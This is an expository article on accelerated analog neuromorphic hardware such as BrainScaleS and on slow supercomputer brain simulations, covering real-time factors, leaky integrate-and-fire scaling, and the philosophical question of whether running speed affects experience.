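# Running brain-like hardware faster or slower than a brain, and whether experience depends on its speed

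## What it means to run a brain model faster or slower than a brain

A brain model is a system, usually electronic, that reproduces some of the activity of networks of nerve cells, or neurons. Neuroscientists build such models to study circuits that are hard to take apart in a living animal. Few models run at exactly the speed of the tissue they copy. Some need minutes to reproduce one second of brain activity, while certain special-purpose chips do so in a ten-thousandth of a second. For most research this difference is a practical matter, but it becomes a philosophical one when somebody asks whether a sufficiently complete model could have experiences, because the only systems that people confidently credit with experience are living nervous systems, which have their own characteristic speeds.

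### How a neuron keeps time

A neuron's thin membrane insulates it fairly well. When signals from other neurons push electrical charge into the cell, the charge collects on the membrane and the voltage across it rises. Some of the charge then leaks away. If enough input arrives before that happens, the voltage reaches a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that passes to other neurons. The voltage then drops and the process starts over. Two inputs that are each too weak to trigger a spike can therefore trigger one together, but only if the second arrives before the charge from the first has leaked away.

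The simplest standard description of this process is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which the textbook chapter Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives from an electrical circuit with a capacitor (which stores charge) and a resistor (through which it leaks). Between spikes the voltage u obeys

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

where u_rest is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the leak, and τ is the membrane time constant, equal to R times the capacitance. With no input, the voltage loses about 63 percent of its distance from rest in each interval of length τ. For a typical neuron τ is around 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and a spike lasts around 1 millisecond.

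The activity of large groups of neurons also rises and falls together, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up the resulting rhythms. *The brain timewise* (Hari and Parkkonen, 2015) puts typical brain rhythms at 10 to 20 cycles per second, or 50 to 100 milliseconds per cycle. *Resonant hierarchies* (Snyder, 2026) lists a wider range, from the slow delta rhythm of deep sleep, whose cycles can last two seconds, to the gamma rhythm, whose cycles last about 33 milliseconds or less.

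In the equation above, τ need not be 10 milliseconds. If a designer divides it by 1,000 and compresses the incoming current in time by the same factor, the voltage traces the same curve in a thousandth of the time. To speed up a whole network, the designer must also shorten the delays between neurons, the decay times at their contact points (the synapses) and the short rest after each spike. If every duration, including τ, shrinks by the same factor, this uniform speeding keeps all the spikes in their original order and proportional spacing. Shortening the membrane time constants but not the delays produces a different network, in which inputs that used to add up may now arrive too far apart to do so.

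### Model time and wall-clock time

Running a brain model involves two measures of time. Model time is the time that passes inside the modelled network, where a membrane response that lasts 10 milliseconds always lasts 10 milliseconds, however fast the machine runs. Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) defines the real-time factor as wall-clock time divided by model time, so a value above 1 means slower than biology and a value below 1 means faster. Engineers who build fast chips usually quote the inverse, the acceleration factor.

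A day has 86,400 seconds. At an acceleration factor of 1,000, a day of model time therefore takes 86.4 seconds on the wall clock, a little under a minute and a half. The same arithmetic applies to the events inside a neuron:

| Speed | Real-time factor | Spike (1 ms) | Membrane time constant (10 ms) | One cycle of a 10-per-second rhythm | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds | 100 days |
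| Biological | 1 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 1 day |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.001 | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds | 100 microseconds | 86.4 seconds |
| 10,000 times faster | 0.0001 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds | 8.64 seconds |

Quoted speed factors can mislead because they may or may not include the time needed to set up a run. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) describes this difference for Spikey, a small chip from Heidelberg University. Its circuits run 10,000 times faster than neurons, but translating the network for the chip and moving data on and off it cut the overall gain to about 50-fold. The 50-fold figure matters to a user waiting for results, but the 10,000-fold figure is the relevant one for questions about experience, since no modelled neuron is active while the data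 are loading.

### Solving the equations and building a circuit that obeys them

A machine can produce a neuron's voltage in two quite different ways. One is conventional simulation, which divides model time into short steps. At each step, the computer calculates and stores every neuron's new voltage, based on its old voltage and any spikes that have arrived. The cortical model that Senk and colleagues discuss needs an update at least every 0.1 milliseconds of model time, or 10,000 times per second of modelled activity.

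Each round covers 0.1 milliseconds of model time, but how long it takes to run depends on the computer. That cortical model represents the tissue under one square millimetre of brain surface, with roughly a hundred thousand neurons and a billion synapses. When it appeared in 2014, one second of model time took several minutes to run. Senk and colleagues report that by 2023 a dedicated machine ran it 20 times faster than real time. This shortened the computation without making the modelled neurons any quicker in model time.

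The alternative is to build a circuit in which real voltages follow the same equation. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues, 2012) describes this approach on Spikey, where the voltage of a modelled neuron is the voltage across an actual capacitor. Charge flows in and leaks out, and a threshold circuit trips when the voltage gets high enough. No processor calculates the voltage, which changes continuously rather than in time steps. Spikey is fast because its small capacitors fill and drain quickly, giving time constants about 10,000 times shorter than a neuron's. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this method "physical modeling" and applies it in BrainScaleS, a larger Heidelberg system. Hardware that imitates features of neural networks in its physical layout is called neuromorphic, and researchers in the field tend to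 say that it emulates a network, whereas an ordinary computer simulates one.

This use of "emulation" is easy to confuse with whole brain emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) repeats the standard definition of a whole brain emulation as a computer system that mimics the internal causal dynamics of an entire brain at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. Such a system could run on an ordinary digital computer, but nobody has built one for a human brain.

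Being fast also means something different for each method. On the analog chip, a physical voltage decays along the same curve as a neuron's, but in a microsecond. The digital machine simulates the 10 milliseconds of a membrane time constant by overwriting a stored number about a hundred times, and the number stays constant between updates. A theory on which experience depends on physical processes could have different implications for the two, even when their real-time factors are equal.

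### Experience, computation and living matter

"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Experience in this sense is narrower than having information available for reasoning and report, which a machine might manage without feeling anything.

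Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever carries it out. It is a special case of functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, much as a heart can be defined by its pumping rather than its material. The computational version adds that these roles are roles in processing information. If it is true, neurons and transistors could support the same experience.

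Biological naturalism is a family of views on which computation alone is not enough for experience, because experience depends on properties of living systems. Its defenders, including John Searle and Anil Seth, disagree about which properties. A familiar analogy is that a computer model of the stomach digests nothing, because digestion requires real acids and enzymes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish a weaker form, in which living matter is needed only because it supports certain functions such as self-maintenance, from a stronger form, in which the biological mechanisms themselves are necessary.

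The digestion comparison is weaker than it first appears, at least against a careful functionalist. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish a system that an observer merely interprets as representing a brain from one that implements the brain's computation. On their account, a machine implements the computation only if its physical states change as the computation requires across the whole range of possible inputs and disturbances, not just along one recorded run. Those states must also be real causal divisions in the machine, not groupings that an observer has chosen. If experience depends on that kind of organisation, which biological naturalists dispute, calling the machine a simulation does not settle whether it has experience. Kanai and Ma's definition requires the right transitions between states but does not specify how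 long each may take.

There is no good evidence that any existing chip or brain simulation has experience, and there is no agreed way to check. Chandaria and colleagues begin from the lack of consensus on how to attribute consciousness, even to living things, and Kanai and Ma do not claim that present digital systems have the organisation their argument requires. The hardware is useful because it makes it possible to ask precisely what would happen if a brain ran a thousand times faster. An engineer can build a small network of model neurons with its time constants divided by a known number, and one can then ask what would follow if the network were a brain.

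### Three views about speed

On the absolute-timescale view, experience requires processes that last for particular lengths of physical time. Perhaps certain activity has to last some tens of milliseconds. A uniformly sped-up system would then lose its experience, or have a different one, once its processes became too short, even if the pattern of spikes stayed the same. Hari and Parkkonen note that the frequencies of brain rhythms stay much the same across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of 17,000, while heart rate and breathing slow down as bodies get bigger. This similarity does not by itself support the absolute-timescale view, because the explanations they relay (the biophysics of neurons, the contraction speed of muscle and the demands of a shared environment) would keep the rhythms steady whether or not experience depended on them.

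The coupling view is that a system must keep pace with a body and its surroundings. It draws on theories that locate experience in the loop between action and perception. On one such theory, to use an example from Chandaria and colleagues, seeing a tomato consists partly in a practical grasp of how its look would change as one moved around it. A brain model running 1,000 times too fast would be poorly suited to this in an ordinary room, because a half-second reach of the arm would take more than eight minutes of model time. If the body and the room are also simulated at the same high speed, the loop is intact, and a supporter of the coupling view has to decide whether a simulated world counts. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes one position on which it would, namely that an emulated brain needs only a working feedback loop with some environment, provided that it can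 adapt to the new body.

According to the relative-dynamics view, only the order and relative timing of internal events matter. Uniform speeding alters neither, so it does not change experience. Most computational functionalists will find this view agreeable, but the usual definition of computation is less strict. As Campero and colleagues point out, it specifies the steps but not how long each one takes, so even relative timing might not matter. The two positions have the same implication for uniform speeding but could differ on a machine whose speed varied as it ran.

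Views about speed do not divide neatly between functionalists and biological naturalists. Someone could hold that experience needs living cells but that the cells may work at any rate, or that it needs 10-millisecond processes but that silicon could run them. In their survey of objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues treat the claim that physical time matters as conflicting with the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism but not with its underlying idea. A timing requirement does not rule out conscious machines, since an engineer could build a machine that ran at the required speed.

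Asking a sped-up system whether its experience has changed would not settle the question. Suppose someone ran an emulation of a person at 1,000 times biological speed, with its inputs sped up to match. It would go through the same spikes in the same order, and so would produce the same sentences, including "everything feels normal". We should expect that sentence on all three views. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, remarks that if time itself passed more quickly or slowly, we would speed up or slow down with it and so presumably would not notice. This is right, but noticing is itself a process inside the system and would be sped up along with the rest. A failure to notice any change is therefore weak evidence that experience has stayed the same, and no evidence that the system has any experience.

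### Whether there is experience, what it is like and how long it lasts

Arguments about speed often conflate three questions: whether the system has experience at all, whether the content of that experience stays the same (red still looks red, and a melody still sounds like a melody), and how long the experience lasts. An absolute-timescale view might concern only the content, for instance if processes below a certain duration still produced experience but no longer bound sounds into a tune. A supporter of relative dynamics can be confident that speeding up a system changes neither the existence nor the content of its experience and still be unsure about the experience's length.

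How long an experience lasts can mean several things. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes an experience's objective duration from its judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, and its felt duration, which is part of the experience itself. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. If an emulation that runs through a day of model time in 86.4 seconds has experience, the objective duration of that experience is 86.4 seconds. If the emulation goes by its internal clock, it will judge that a day has passed. The felt duration is harder to determine, because time presumably seems neither fast nor slow to a mind running at its normal rate. Mogensen allows that an emulated brain might conceivably fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours, but denies that a pain is worse merely because it feels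 longer.

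## BrainScaleS: analog circuits that run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than neurons

BrainScaleS is a family of neuromorphic systems from Heidelberg University, where the small Spikey chip also originated. The first generation usually runs 10,000 times faster than biology and the second 1,000 times faster. These speeds come from the electrical properties of the circuits rather than from an efficient program, just as a short pendulum swings faster than a long one.

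### Where the speed comes from

As on Spikey, the capacitors are small, so they drain quickly, and a strong leak drains them even faster. A hypothetical 1-picofarad capacitor leaking through a resistance of 10 million ohms has a time constant of 10 microseconds. To match a neuron's time constant of 10 milliseconds, it would need a resistance of 10 billion ohms, which would make the leak 1,000 times weaker.

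*Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* attributes the second generation's speed to its small capacitances and comparatively large currents. The review *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* adds that the design saves space on the chip, because letting the whole system run fast allowed the Heidelberg engineers to use smaller capacitors.

Analog circuits do not have to be fast. Dynap-SEL, an analog chip from the University of Zurich, has synaptic circuits with time constants of tens of milliseconds, much like those in living tissue (Thakur, Molin and colleagues, 2018, *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*). Designers set an analog chip's speed, within limits, by choosing its capacitors and currents.

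### Why the voltage follows the same path

The leaky integrate-and-fire equation makes it possible to check that a faster circuit really does the same thing sooner. With the capacitance C and the leak conductance g (the inverse of the resistance R) written separately, it reads

C · du/dt = −g · (u − u_rest) + I(t)

and the time constant τ is C/g. Let k be the acceleration factor, and let s = t/k be the time on a clock beside the chip. The chip needs a voltage v that takes the same values as u, only k times sooner, so v(s) = u(ks). Its rate of change is then k times greater: dv/ds = k · du/dt. Substituting this into the equation gives

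(C/k) · dv/ds = −g · (v − u_rest) + I(ks)

This is the original equation with a capacitor k times smaller and the input compressed in time. Multiplying both sides by k gives a second recipe:

C · dv/ds = −(k · g) · (v − u_rest) + k · I(ks)

A designer can also keep the capacitor the same size and make the leak and the input currents k times stronger. This gives the same time constant, τ/k, as shrinking the capacitor, and a designer can combine the two methods. That is why the explanation of the chip's speed includes both small capacitances and large currents.

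In a network, most of a neuron's input is spikes from other neurons, so the match between model and chip has to be shown one spike at a time. Suppose the two have matched up to some moment. The next neuron to reach its threshold does so at time t in the model and t/k on the chip. If the chip's delays, synaptic decay times and rest periods are also k times shorter, the receiving neurons get the same input k times faster, and the chip still matches the model at the next spike.

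With τ = 10 milliseconds and k = 1,000, the chip's time constant is 10 microseconds. Suppose an input raises the model neuron's voltage 10 millivolts above rest. About 3.7 millivolts remain after 10 milliseconds, and about 1.4 after 20. On the chip, the voltage reaches the same values after 10 and 20 microseconds. If a second input arrives 5 milliseconds after the first in the model, or 5 microseconds after it on the chip, 61 percent of the first input's effect remains. If the input timing were not compressed, the second input would reach the chip 5 milliseconds after the first. By then 500 time constants would have passed, and nothing would remain of the first input's effect.

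The chip also uses larger voltages than a neuron does. Thakur and colleagues report about 500 millivolts between reset and threshold on the first-generation system. The argument still holds, because scaling voltage by a constant factor, like compressing time, leaves the form of the equation unchanged.

### The wafer and the chip

Factories normally cut a silicon wafer into separate chips. For the first generation, BrainScaleS-1, the Heidelberg group left a 20-centimetre wafer whole and had extra wiring laid across it to connect its 384 chips. Thakur and colleagues attribute this choice to the speed of the artificial neurons. If a cortical neuron fires 10 times a second, the circuit that models it fires 100,000 times a second, and that much traffic would be hard to carry over ordinary connections between separate chips.

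Each of the 384 chips on a wafer has 512 neuron circuits, so a wafer has nearly 200,000 of them, along with about 44 million synapse circuits. A single neuron circuit takes input from only about 220 synapses, but users can join up to 64 neuron circuits into one larger neuron with about 14,000 synapses. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine room with 20 such wafers, each in a frame half a metre across. Some circuits on every wafer are faulty, but users can switch them off and work with the rest.

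Only the neurons and synapses are analog. When a neuron circuit fires, the wafer sends a digital pulse with a 6-bit label identifying the sender. Within the wafer, the pulse carries no timestamp, and the receiving synapse responds when the pulse arrives. The system is therefore a hybrid of continuously changing voltages and discrete messages. This somewhat resembles biology, since living neurons also send brief, nearly uniform spikes.

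BrainScaleS-2, the second generation, fits 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits on one small chip and usually runs at 1,000 times biological speed. Its two digital processors can read the analog circuits and alter the synapses while the network is active. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, stress that, as on Spikey, no processor solves the neurons' equations while the network runs.

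As a result, users cannot pause the network partway through a run. Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*, compare a run to a laboratory experiment, in which the user prepares the system, starts it and records what happens, but cannot repeat it exactly. Preparation can take far longer than the run. A complete reconfiguration takes about 100 milliseconds, during which an active network would cover 100 seconds of model time.

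The hardware also limits the size of the network. A digital processor can simulate many neurons by updating them in turn, but an analog neuron needs its own circuit all the time, so a larger network needs more chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, present a rack-mounted case for up to 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. They took their measurements on a four-chip prototype and expect that the same approach could join at least 120 chips, for some 61,000 neurons, which is less than a third of the number of neuron circuits on one first-generation wafer.

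In 2026 Heidelberg University still lists BrainScaleS-2 as its latest generation, with uses including models of neural tissue, machine learning and fast robot control. Much of the published work is on small networks or single neurons. Researchers also still study the wafer system, partly to work out how to fit large networks onto it.

### A piece of cortex on one wafer

The largest biological model in question here is the cortical microcircuit that supercomputer teams have also competed to simulate. In its published form it has nearly seven times as many synapses as a wafer provides. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, had to alter it considerably before it would fit:

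| Feature | Published model | Version on the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 80,000 | 7,712 |
| Synapses | About 300 million | 2,373,933 |
| Strength of each synapse | Original values | Stronger, to make up for missing inputs |
| Input from outside the circuit | Random spikes | A constant current |
| Effect of a spike on its target | A set current | A change in conductance, so the current depends on the target's voltage |
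| Fading of synaptic input | Fast | Slower, to suit the circuits |

The number of synapses fell much more than the number of neurons because the team kept the chance of a connection between any two neurons the same. With a tenth of the neurons, each one has a tenth as many possible partners, so the total number of connections drops to about a hundredth. The wafer's wiring could not fit all of these, so the team also dropped the rest from the model.

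The altered network ran at the wafer's usual speed, 10,000 times faster than real time. Over nine seconds of model time, the firing rates in its eight groups of neurons were comparable with those in an ordinary computer simulation of the same network. When the team checked the wafer again after 53 minutes, or more than a year of model time, the network was still stable.

Schmidt and colleagues put the wafer's throughput at 162 billion synaptic events per second of wall-clock time. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so a spike that reaches 300 synapses counts 300 times. Each neuron in the altered network feeds 308 synapses on average, which implies roughly 530 million spikes per second across the wafer, or 68,000 per neuron. In model time, that is about 7 spikes per neuron per second, an ordinary rate for cortex. Senk and colleagues' review of the microcircuit contest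 gives the 162 billion figure as spikes per second, which overstates the firing by a factor of about 300.

The network ran for a year of model time without plasticity, meaning that its synapses could not strengthen or weaken with use. Early activity therefore could not leave a lasting trace in its connections, and the run included none of the learning and forgetting that occur in an animal's brain over a year.

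The wafer and the computer simulation both ran the altered network, so their agreement is evidence that the wafer runs that network roughly as it should, but not that it reproduces the published microcircuit at 10,000 times its normal speed. The published model attracted attention because it had the natural number of synapses per neuron, which removed doubts about how shrinking a network changes its activity. Shrinking the model to run on the wafer brings those doubts back, so Senk and colleagues leave the wafer run out of their main comparison.

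### Where exact scaling breaks down

The derivation requires every duration to shrink by the same factor, but some durations on the hardware do not. The most important is the time a spike takes to travel. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues, 2014) reports that a spike on the wafer takes about 120 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to affect a neuron on the same chip, and up to about 100 more to cross the whole wafer. At an acceleration factor of 10,000, this is 1.2 to 2.2 milliseconds of model time. That is a plausible delay between nearby neurons in a brain, but users cannot adjust it.

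It also means that changing the speed changes the network. If a user lengthens all the neurons' time constants so that the wafer runs at only 5,000 times biological speed, spikes still take the same number of nanoseconds to arrive, but that delay now equals only 0.6 to 1.1 milliseconds of model time. The connections have become twice as fast relative to everything else. The second generation has the same problem when a network spans several chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between chips, which is about a tenth of a typical membrane time constant at 1,000 times biological speed. They suggest lowering the speed for networks that cannot tolerate such delays.

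Heavy traffic can disturb the timing further or lose spikes. On the wafer, groups of 64 neurons share a line that carries one pulse at a time. If several fire together, their pulses queue in a fixed order of priority. Petrovici and colleagues estimate that the wafer may discard some pulses if a group's combined rate exceeds 10,000 spikes per second of model time for more than 6.4 milliseconds. This would be rare, because the neurons would have to average more than 150 spikes a second each. Spikes that enter or leave the wafer can also be delayed, irregularly timed or lost, as Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*. The controlling electronics can time an input spike only to the nearest 8 nanoseconds, or 0.08 milliseconds of model time.

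Missing synapses are a different kind of fault, because they would be missing at any speed. The wafer has a limited number of lines, and its switches can connect only some pairs of them, so a network may need a connection that the hardware cannot make. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) attributes part of this loss to the hardware and part to the software that places neurons on it, so better software could recover some of the lost synapses.

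Small manufacturing differences between analog circuits give two neurons with the same settings slightly different time constants and thresholds. Strictly speaking, the network therefore has no single acceleration factor. If one neuron's time constant is 5 percent too long, its voltage decays slightly too slowly relative to its neighbours'. Calibration corrects much of this variation but not all of it. The wafer's analog memory cells also store slightly different values each time they are written to. When Petrovici and colleagues modelled the whole system, they assumed errors of around 20 percent in synaptic strengths.

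Even when the settings stay the same, electrical noise makes successive runs diverge. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) applied the same one-millisecond current several times to one neuron on a BrainScaleS-2 chip. The first spikes lined up well across runs, but later ones drifted further apart, although the general shape of the response stayed the same. One millisecond on the chip represents one second of model time, so the runs stopped matching exactly within a second of model time.

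Slow processes have to be accelerated separately. Plasticity in a brain takes place over seconds, hours and longer, and a faster membrane does not accelerate it. If a chip's neurons ran 1,000 times too fast but its synapses changed at their biological rate, a change that takes an hour in an animal would take 1,000 hours of model time, or about six weeks. On BrainScaleS-2, analog sensors in each synapse measure how closely the spikes on either side of it coincide, and the two digital processors use these measurements to calculate new strengths. The sensors are fast for the same reason as the neurons. The processors are ordinary digital machines, and must finish within a millisecond any work the model needs done once a second. A model that included hormones, sleep or growth would need accelerated versions of those too.

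How much these departures matter depends on the network. Petrovici and colleagues tested three networks in software, including a model of memory in the upper layers of the cortex, and decided beforehand which features of each network's behaviour had to be preserved. The memory model tolerated errors in synaptic strength well, but missing synapses changed how its neurons responded. Strengthening the remaining synapses, or making some groups of neurons smaller, restored the desired pattern of activity and the network's function, though the individual spikes were not the same.

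This bears on the relative-dynamics view, which holds that speeding up every process equally doesn't change experience. Supporters of the view can't reasonably require every spike to match exactly, since a living brain is also noisy and wouldn't repeat its own spikes exactly either. But if an approximate match is enough, they have to specify which features must match and how closely. A network with the right firing rates but the wrong delays might meet one such standard and not another. The hardware doesn't help settle which standard is right, because nobody knows which features of neural activity matter for experience.

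### Continuous change at an unbiological speed

In a BrainScaleS neuron, charge collects on the membrane and leaks away much as it does in a cell. People who doubt that a digital computer could have experiences sometimes object that it replaces a continuous physical process with a series of calculations. Sound or not, that objection does not apply to this membrane. The activity also does not need a computer to drive it from moment to moment. Vogginger and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which neurons on a wafer were still firing an hour after the initial stimulus, driven only by one another's spikes. At 10,000 times biological speed, an hour is about 417 days of model time.

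Yet a decay that takes 10 milliseconds in a neuron takes one microsecond on that wafer. On Dynap-SEL, which also uses analog circuits, comparable processes take about as long as they do in a brain. Continuous dynamics and biological speed always occur together in nervous systems, so it is easy to mistake an argument that one matters for an argument that the other does. Engineers can build hardware with only one of the two. A philosopher who holds that experience needs continuous physical change therefore has no reason to insist on 10 milliseconds, and a supporter of the absolute-timescale view needs an argument about duration itself.

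## Supercomputer simulations that run slower than the brain

An accelerated analog chip's capacitors and currents determine its speed, whereas a digital simulation's speed depends on how much arithmetic and message-passing each moment of model time requires and how quickly the machine can do it. Simulations of very large networks have usually taken far longer to run than the brain activity they represent.

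### One step of a simulation

To simulate a large network, a supercomputer divides the neurons among its processors. At each time step, often 0.1 milliseconds of model time, all the processors go through the same cycle together. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) splits this cycle into four phases, using the terms of NEST, a popular simulation program.

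In the update phase, each processor calculates the new voltage of its own neurons and records which of them have crossed the threshold. A processor with several neurons may update them in turn. In the collocate phase, it packs the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into a short list. In the communicate phase, the processors exchange their lists. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up which of its own neurons receive synapses from the listed neurons, and adds the strength of each synapse to the target neuron's buffer. The model clock then moves forward by 0.1 milliseconds and the cycle starts again.

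The buffer has a slot for each of the coming steps, because spikes take time to travel and some connections are slower than others. Suppose a neuron fires at step 1,000 and its connection to a second neuron has a delay of 1.5 milliseconds. The program puts the synapse's strength in the slot for step 1,015, and the second neuron receives it then. The result is the same whether the message crosses the machine in a microsecond or a tenth of a second, as long as it arrives before the machine starts on step 1,015.

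A slow message therefore makes a digital simulation take longer, but the spike still arrives at the right moment of model time because the processors wait for it. On BrainScaleS's analog wafer, a pulse that takes too long on the wires also arrives late in model time, which changes how the network behaves.

### Why some steps take longer than others

Every step covers the same amount of model time, but some steps take more work than others. The update phase takes about the same work each time, because every neuron needs a new voltage whether it fires or not. The work of delivery depends on how many neurons have fired. Schöfmann and colleagues' test network has 77,169 neurons that fire 3.2 times a second on average, so about 25 of them fire in a typical step. Each has 3,880 outgoing synapses on average, which makes some 96,000 deliveries to scattered places in memory. If 50 neurons fire in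 the next step, the number of deliveries doubles.

The processors also have to wait for one another. Schöfmann and colleagues' machine runs 35,328 strands of computation in parallel, each handling an average of only 2.7 deliveries per step. They estimate that the busiest strand handles between 5 and 14 times the average, depending on how they arrange the network, and the others can't continue until it has finished.

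On a bigger machine, the size of the messages becomes a problem. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for simulating a whole human brain. Its messages average 357 bytes, and the longest is 53,320 bytes. Supercomputer networks work best with packets larger than that average, so the program bundles small messages together. Because delays between neurons average about 76 steps, it can also send some spikes before they are due. It sends the spikes that are due now first, then uses any spare capacity for later ones. The target neuron still receives each spike at the proper step, even if the spike reaches the right processor early.

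A simulation's speed depends so much on how often its neurons fire that a reported speed means little without a firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites an earlier model on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing. At five spikes per second, it would run around 3,200 times slower than real time.

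### From the K computer to a whole human brain

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K supercomputer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons connected by 10.4 trillion synapses. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. At that speed, a membrane response with a time constant of 10 milliseconds would take 24 seconds to decay by 63 percent, and one cycle of a 10-per-second brain rhythm would last four minutes.

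The team used the network to test the software and the machine. Its neurons had random connections, and the team did not expect it to reveal anything new about the brain. It ran slowly mostly because of its size. The synapses and other data filled about a petabyte of memory, more than any single processor could hold, so the program had to spread the network over the whole machine and keep the parts synchronized. RIKEN estimated that the network was 1 percent of the size of a human brain's, and Markus Diesmann, who led the team, predicted that the next generation of supercomputers would be able to simulate the whole brain's network.

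The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, was much smaller than the K computer's simulation but modeled each neuron in far more detail. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neulite, the project behind its simulation software. Each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, and the program calculates the voltage in each one. Even so, simulating a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire. He added that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

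The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) compares watching the simulated cortex to watching biology in real time. That can only be true of a recording played back at higher speed. The model also leaves out the way synapses change with experience and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov himself warned that a brain model on a supercomputer is not necessarily complete or accurate.

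Feng and colleagues' 2026 run is the largest so far. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, and used 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Diesmann's prediction has come true, at least in the number of neurons and synapses. Brain scans supplied the density of neurons and the likelihood of connections between small blocks of tissue, but the program draws the individual synapses at random. Because the synapses do not change during the run, the program can regenerate them when needed instead of storing them in memory.

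The main part of the computation took about 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues report how well the program scales rather than a real-time factor, so the speed of this run can't be compared with those on the K computer and Fugaku. Their scaling tests still help separate size from speed. When they enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the computing time hardly changed, although communication took somewhat longer. The same whole-brain network ran nearly four times faster on four times as many nodes.

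### A patch of cortex becomes a race

Schöfmann and colleagues used the cortical microcircuit for their tests, a network model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. The Heidelberg group had to shrink the same model to fit it on a BrainScaleS wafer.

This model was a good choice of benchmark for several reasons. It has a natural number of synapses per neuron, and larger models are less densely connected, so a machine that can simulate it has already met one of the hardest demands. NEST has included a working version since 2015, so anyone could get one. The first simulations were also slow enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

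Before a result counts, a team has to show that its version of the network behaves correctly. Teams compare firing rates, the irregularity of the gaps between spikes, and how far neurons tend to fire together. They don't require identical spikes, because the connections and starting voltages are partly random. Senk and colleagues point out that this test is fairly easy to pass. When one study replaced all the synaptic strengths within each group of connections with their average, the measure of firing together was the same. A fast machine can therefore pass without reproducing every detail of the published network.

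The results below come from Senk and colleagues' review, except for the last, which is Schöfmann and colleagues' own.

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 20 times slower |
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 2.5 times slower |
| 2018 | One graphics chip | 1.8 | 1.8 times slower |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | Same speed |
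| 2021 | One graphics chip | 0.7 | 1.4 times faster |
| 2022 | Ordinary processors, 2 nodes | 0.53 | 1.9 times faster |
| 2022 | Programmable chips (IBM INC-3000) | 0.25 | 4 times faster |
| 2023 | One graphics chip | 0.27 | 3.7 times faster |
| 2023 | Programmable chips (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 20 times faster |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 22.7 times faster |

Small differences between rows don't mean much, because some teams fed the network a constant current and others used random spikes, which take more computation.

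SpiNNaker is a machine from the University of Manchester with large numbers of small, low-power processors. Its designers meant it to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave properly. In 2018 the processors could not finish such short steps in time, so the team slowed the whole machine down by a factor of 20. A year later, a second team ran the microcircuit in real time on the same kind of chip, using twice as many boards and dividing the work of handling spikes among more processors. They kept the neurons' equations the same but changed the starting voltages, because too many neurons had been starting above the threshold and firing at once, which overloaded the first step.

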